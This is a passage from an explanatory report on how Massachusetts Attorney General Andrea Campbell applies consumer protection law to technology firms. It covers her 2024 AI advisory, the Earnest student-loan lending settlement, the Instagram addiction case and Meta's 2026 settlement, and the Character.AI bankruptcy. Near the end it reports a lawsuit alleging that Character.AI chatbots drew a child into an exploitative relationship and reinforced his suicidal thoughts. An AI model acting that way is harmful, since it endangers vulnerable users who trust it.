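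The legislature may change the law before he rules. In June the House voted to restrict the auditor to four categories of administrative functions (WBUR, *Mass. House votes to narrow scope of 2024 legislative audit law*, 2026). By December both chambers were considering a bill that could narrow the audit law and weaken a public records measure that DiZoglio championed and voters approved in November (Smith, *A ‘limited check,’ or ‘moving the goalposts?’*, 2026). The Senate's part of the case continues in January 2027. If DiZoglio wins and the legislature still refuses to comply, she will need Campbell's permission again to ask for an order compelling it.

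## How has her office used consumer protection law against technology companies and AI products?

Campbell has more freedom in consumer protection than in policing and housing, where much of what she wanted depended on legislators, judges or town voters. Her main tool is Chapter 93A, the 1967 Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act. It lets her investigate a company, write rules for a whole industry and sue, all on her own authority.

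### How Chapter 93A works

The act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade but does not define them. Courts generally treat a practice as deceptive if it could lead a reasonable consumer to act differently than they otherwise would. A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies, for example if it is oppressive and substantially harms consumers.

The attorney general can demand documents and testimony before she sues anyone. If she wins in court, a judge can order the company to stop and to repay its customers. The judge can also fine it up to $5,000 for each violation that it knew or should have known was illegal, which can add up to a large sum when many customers are affected. Many companies settle first by signing an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise that the attorney general files in court.

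She can also write regulations that define which practices are unfair or deceptive. Campbell did this for "junk fees", the charges a business adds late in a purchase. Since September 2, 2025, sellers who advertise a price have had to show the total, including every mandatory charge, and say which charges are optional. Companies that sell subscriptions must also give customers a simple way to cancel. Before these rules, a ticket seller could have argued in court about whether a $15 service fee added at checkout was deceptive, but sellers now know the answer in advance.

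### The 2024 AI advisory

Campbell has not written regulations of that kind for AI. Instead, on April 16, 2024, she issued an advisory explaining how her office interprets existing laws. It was the first guidance from a state attorney general to businesses on using AI, according to Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024).

The *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*, issued by Campbell's office, addresses developers, suppliers and users of AI, so both the firm that builds a credit model and the bank that buys it have duties. Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover ordinary scoring software as well as chatbots. To show that Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection act, can apply to new products, Campbell's lawyers quoted a 1983 court opinion that said the act was meant "to grow and change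 with the times."

They listed six practices as unfair or deceptive, and said the list was not complete:

- falsely advertising an AI system's quality, value or usability, such as claiming a function it lacks
- supplying a system that is defective or impractical for the advertised purpose
- misrepresenting its reliability, safety or performance
- selling or using a system that is unfit for its ordinary purpose, or for a buyer's specific purpose that the supplier knows about
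- using deepfakes, cloned voices or chatbots to trick people into a deal or into giving up personal information
- breaking other Massachusetts laws that protect public health, safety or welfare

Some of the examples concern marketing claims. A company may not call a product fully automated if people do part of the work. It also may not claim without testing that a system is as accurate as a human, free from bias or safe from malicious use. Selling a system that works in the laboratory but is not robust enough for real conditions can count as a breach of warranty.

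The last item on the list is the most far-reaching because it turns violations of other laws into violations of Chapter 93A. The state's anti-discrimination law covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, and Campbell's lawyers applied it to algorithms. The data security law requires companies to protect the personal information their systems use and to notify people of breaches. A federal credit law requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for turning someone down, even if a model made the decision.

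The advisory created no new law and does not require developers to register their models, test them before release or get a license. *Massachusetts AG Says Consumer Protection, Civil Rights, and Data Privacy Laws Apply*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, found "not much surprising" in it, since federal agencies had covered much of the same ground, but said it helped clarify existing law. The advisory served mainly as a warning. In the press release, republished by the National Consumer Law Center as NCLC (2024), Campbell said that "my office intends to enforce these laws accordingly."

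### Earnest and automated lending

She followed through fifteen months later, on July 10, 2025, when she announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used models to decide who got a loan and at what interest rate. Campbell had proposed limits on another use of credit data, employers' credit checks, in 2016 and 2021.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* explains how Chapter 93A, the state's 1967 consumer protection law, can apply to an algorithm. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored each applicant, and a higher score meant a better interest rate. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a given college fail to repay. Campbell's office alleged that using this figure penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white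 ones. That would violate the federal credit law, and therefore Chapter 93A. Because such a claim rests on the model's results, the state did not have to show that anyone at Earnest meant to discriminate.

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before looking at whether they could repay. The office alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin.

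Other allegations concerned the notices that Earnest sent to people it turned down. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the factors in the models, such as the applicant's college. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to work out the lending model's reason for the rejection without being able to see it.

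Earnest's staff were also part of the problem. Until 2018, they could override the model with no written policy on when to do so, for instance to offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office alleged that Earnest later designed another model for new student loans partly to copy the earlier decisions, and that it never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups.

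Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing. Besides paying, it agreed to:

- test its models for unfair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update
- stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rankings
- end the automatic rejection of non-citizens without green cards
- use models whose decisions people can interpret, and check that each rejection notice is accurate
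- keep records of its lending decisions for four years
- send Campbell's office a compliance report, then annual reports for three more years

The money went to the state, and Campbell could decide how to use it. Rejected applicants could receive some, but the agreement did not guarantee them anything.

In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), Campbell said the settlement with Earnest would "put lenders on notice". The headline's phrase "unlawful practices through AI use" makes the technology sound newer than it was. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, and the company stopped using the Cohort Default Rate more than six years before the advisory. That fits Campbell's claim that the advisory added no new duties, because her office could apply older laws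 to conduct from 2017.

*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, described the case as an example of states stepping in while the federal government scaled back enforcement. Campbell was also suing the Trump administration over other matters at the time.

### Do companies know what the law requires?

The usual objection to applying old, broad statutes to AI is that developers cannot tell in advance what is illegal. Orrick noted that "unfair or deceptive" is loosely defined. The advisory bans "defective" systems and mentions that AI generates false information, but sets no acceptable error rate. A developer could reasonably wonder whether a chatbot that usually gives good answers but sometimes invents facts is legal.

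Campbell's side can reply that the broad wording is deliberate. A list of banned tricks written in 1967 would not have mentioned voice cloning, and it would have given companies an incentive to invent ones it missed. Some business leaders also welcomed the advisory as a step toward clarity. Jim Rooney, head of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, said in the press release that businesses needed to be able to follow the law "in a predictable fashion".

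For lenders this reply is fairly strong. Credit law already bars them from discriminating and requires them to give accurate reasons, and the Earnest agreement shows what kind of testing and record-keeping Campbell expects. The reply is weaker for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for many different things. The agreement also binds only Earnest, and no judge ruled on Campbell's reading of the law. She could give developers more certainty by writing AI regulations, as she did for junk fees, though detailed rules might go out of date quickly.

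In July 2026, the state Senate passed a bill that would require independent reviews of leading AI labs' most advanced models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Chapter 93A has no such requirement. OpenAI objected that differing state laws cause "confusion", while its competitor Anthropic supported the bill, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. As of August, neither the House nor Governor Healey had agreed to the bill.

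### The case against Instagram

In her biggest technology case, Campbell sued Instagram and its owner, Meta, in state court on October 24, 2023. Her office had co-led a nationwide investigation of Instagram since 2021, when Healey was attorney general.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026) describes the complaint's four counts. The first was that Meta unfairly designed Instagram to make young people use it compulsively. The company sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay. Campbell's lawyers pointed to about forty types of notification that Instagram turned on by default, feeds that never end, and posts that disappear after a day. They compared refreshing the feed to pulling a slot machine's lever, and alleged that Meta had deliberately added a delay to build anticipation.

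The second count accused Meta of telling the public that Instagram was safe when its own studies suggested otherwise. The third alleged that Meta knew hundreds of thousands of children under 13 had Instagram accounts, though it said it kept them off the platform. The last count alleged that all this amounted to a public nuisance, a legal claim for harm to the public as a whole.

#### Meta's defenses

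Meta relied mainly on Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law. Congress passed it after two court decisions about defamatory posts, in which a service that left its users' posts alone escaped liability, while one that removed some offensive posts became liable for the rest. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher" of information that someone else provided.

A Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, and on April 10, 2026, the SJC unanimously agreed that Section 230 did not block it. Justice Dalila Wendlandt looked to older defamation law, in which a publisher was liable for spreading another person's harmful statement. Section 230 therefore blocks a claim only if it concerns both the spreading and the content. Campbell's lawyers blamed Meta's own design choices and statements about safety, not any particular post.

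CommonWealth Beacon's *In first ruling of its kind* reported that the decision was the first of its kind. The decision had sharp critics. The blog post *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* argued that the court had severely limited, and perhaps eliminated, Section 230 in Massachusetts. The critics have a point about the endless feed, because the harm of the feature is hard to separate from the appeal of the posts. Nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of blank pages. The deception counts are stronger because they rest on what Meta's executives said.

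The ruling also did not establish that Campbell's allegations were true. The court had to assume they were, and it agreed to hear only the Section 230 question. Volokh (2026), in *Massachusetts High Court*, pointed out that the court did not decide whether Meta had broken state law or had a First Amendment defense. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026) summarizes the group's argument that the First Amendment also required dismissal, because the case was really about Meta publishing other people's speech.

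In June, Meta again argued that posts by users caused any harm to teenagers, and that the First Amendment and federal law protected Instagram's features, according to Law360's *Meta Tries Again To End Mass. Instagram Addiction Case*. Its lawyers compared designing Instagram to choosing stories for a newspaper's front page, and Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge* reported that the judge pushed back. On July 29 a judge agreed to hold a trial without a jury in May 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*.

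#### The August 2026 settlement

Four weeks later, on August 26, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. The deal covers Massachusetts. Campbell's office said in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) that the state and Meta would jointly ask the court to approve it and end the 2023 case.

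A federal judge in California approved the deal for 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The approval did not close the Massachusetts case, which was in state court. No state receives its guaranteed money until a court enters that state's own judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

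Massachusetts is due about $366 million over ten years. Part of that settles a separate matter, Facebook's failure to protect users' data from the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Most of the product changes match complaints in Campbell's lawsuit.

| What Campbell's lawsuit criticized | What Meta agreed to for users aged 13 to 18 |
|---|---|
| Constant notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and silent ones during school hours |
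| Endless feeds and autoplay | Prompts to turn off autoplay and personalized feeds, and breaks after 15, 60 and 90 minutes |
| Unpredictable rewards such as "likes" | No like counts on teenagers' own posts |
| Weak checks on children under 13 | A ban on under-13s, and a more accurate age check within a year |

Teenagers will also have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, with no access from midnight to 6 a.m. Parents who link their accounts to their children's can loosen these limits. Campbell's office listed no change to disappearing posts or to the delay when a user refreshes the feed.

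Jackson (2026) reported in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Because there was no trial, no court has found that Instagram's design broke Massachusetts law. Jackson also described a worry that the states had won terms that would be unconstitutional if a law or court imposed them. Meta agreed to the terms, but it can give up only its own rights, and teenagers have some free speech rights too. Age checks can also affect adults who want to stay anonymous, although the deal bars Meta from requiring government identification.

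The deal's biggest weakness is that it binds one company and guarantees the teen protections for only five years. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Campbell sued TikTok in October 2024 with similar claims about addictive design, and the case was still pending in August 2026. CommonWealth Beacon (2026) compared the Meta deal to her 2024 settlement with Uber and Lyft, which set pay and benefit standards for their drivers but did not cover DoorDash or Instacart.

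The Meta deal gives other companies and legislators a reason to act. If platforms such as TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections and pay Massachusetts $150 million, Meta will match that amount, bringing its total payment to about $516 million. A state law that forces the changes on every platform could also trigger the extra payment. Campbell called the settlement "a floor" and urged legislators to go further. She had already helped introduce the STUDY Act, a bill to protect young people online and keep phones out of schools.

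### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Campbell is also concerned about chatbots' effects on children. Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and some that could pass as therapists or doctors. Massachusetts and several other states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a child. The suit alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

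The company behind Character.AI later went into bankruptcy. A bankrupt company may sell its business or assets to pay its creditors, and Character.AI holds records of users' private conversations with its chatbots, including about their mental health and relationships. On October 14, 2026, Campbell and other attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. They raised concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and asked for protections for children and other consumers in any sale, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

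The notice was a request to protect users during the bankruptcy, not a new consumer protection lawsuit. Eight states sued OpenAI that month, but Massachusetts was not among them.
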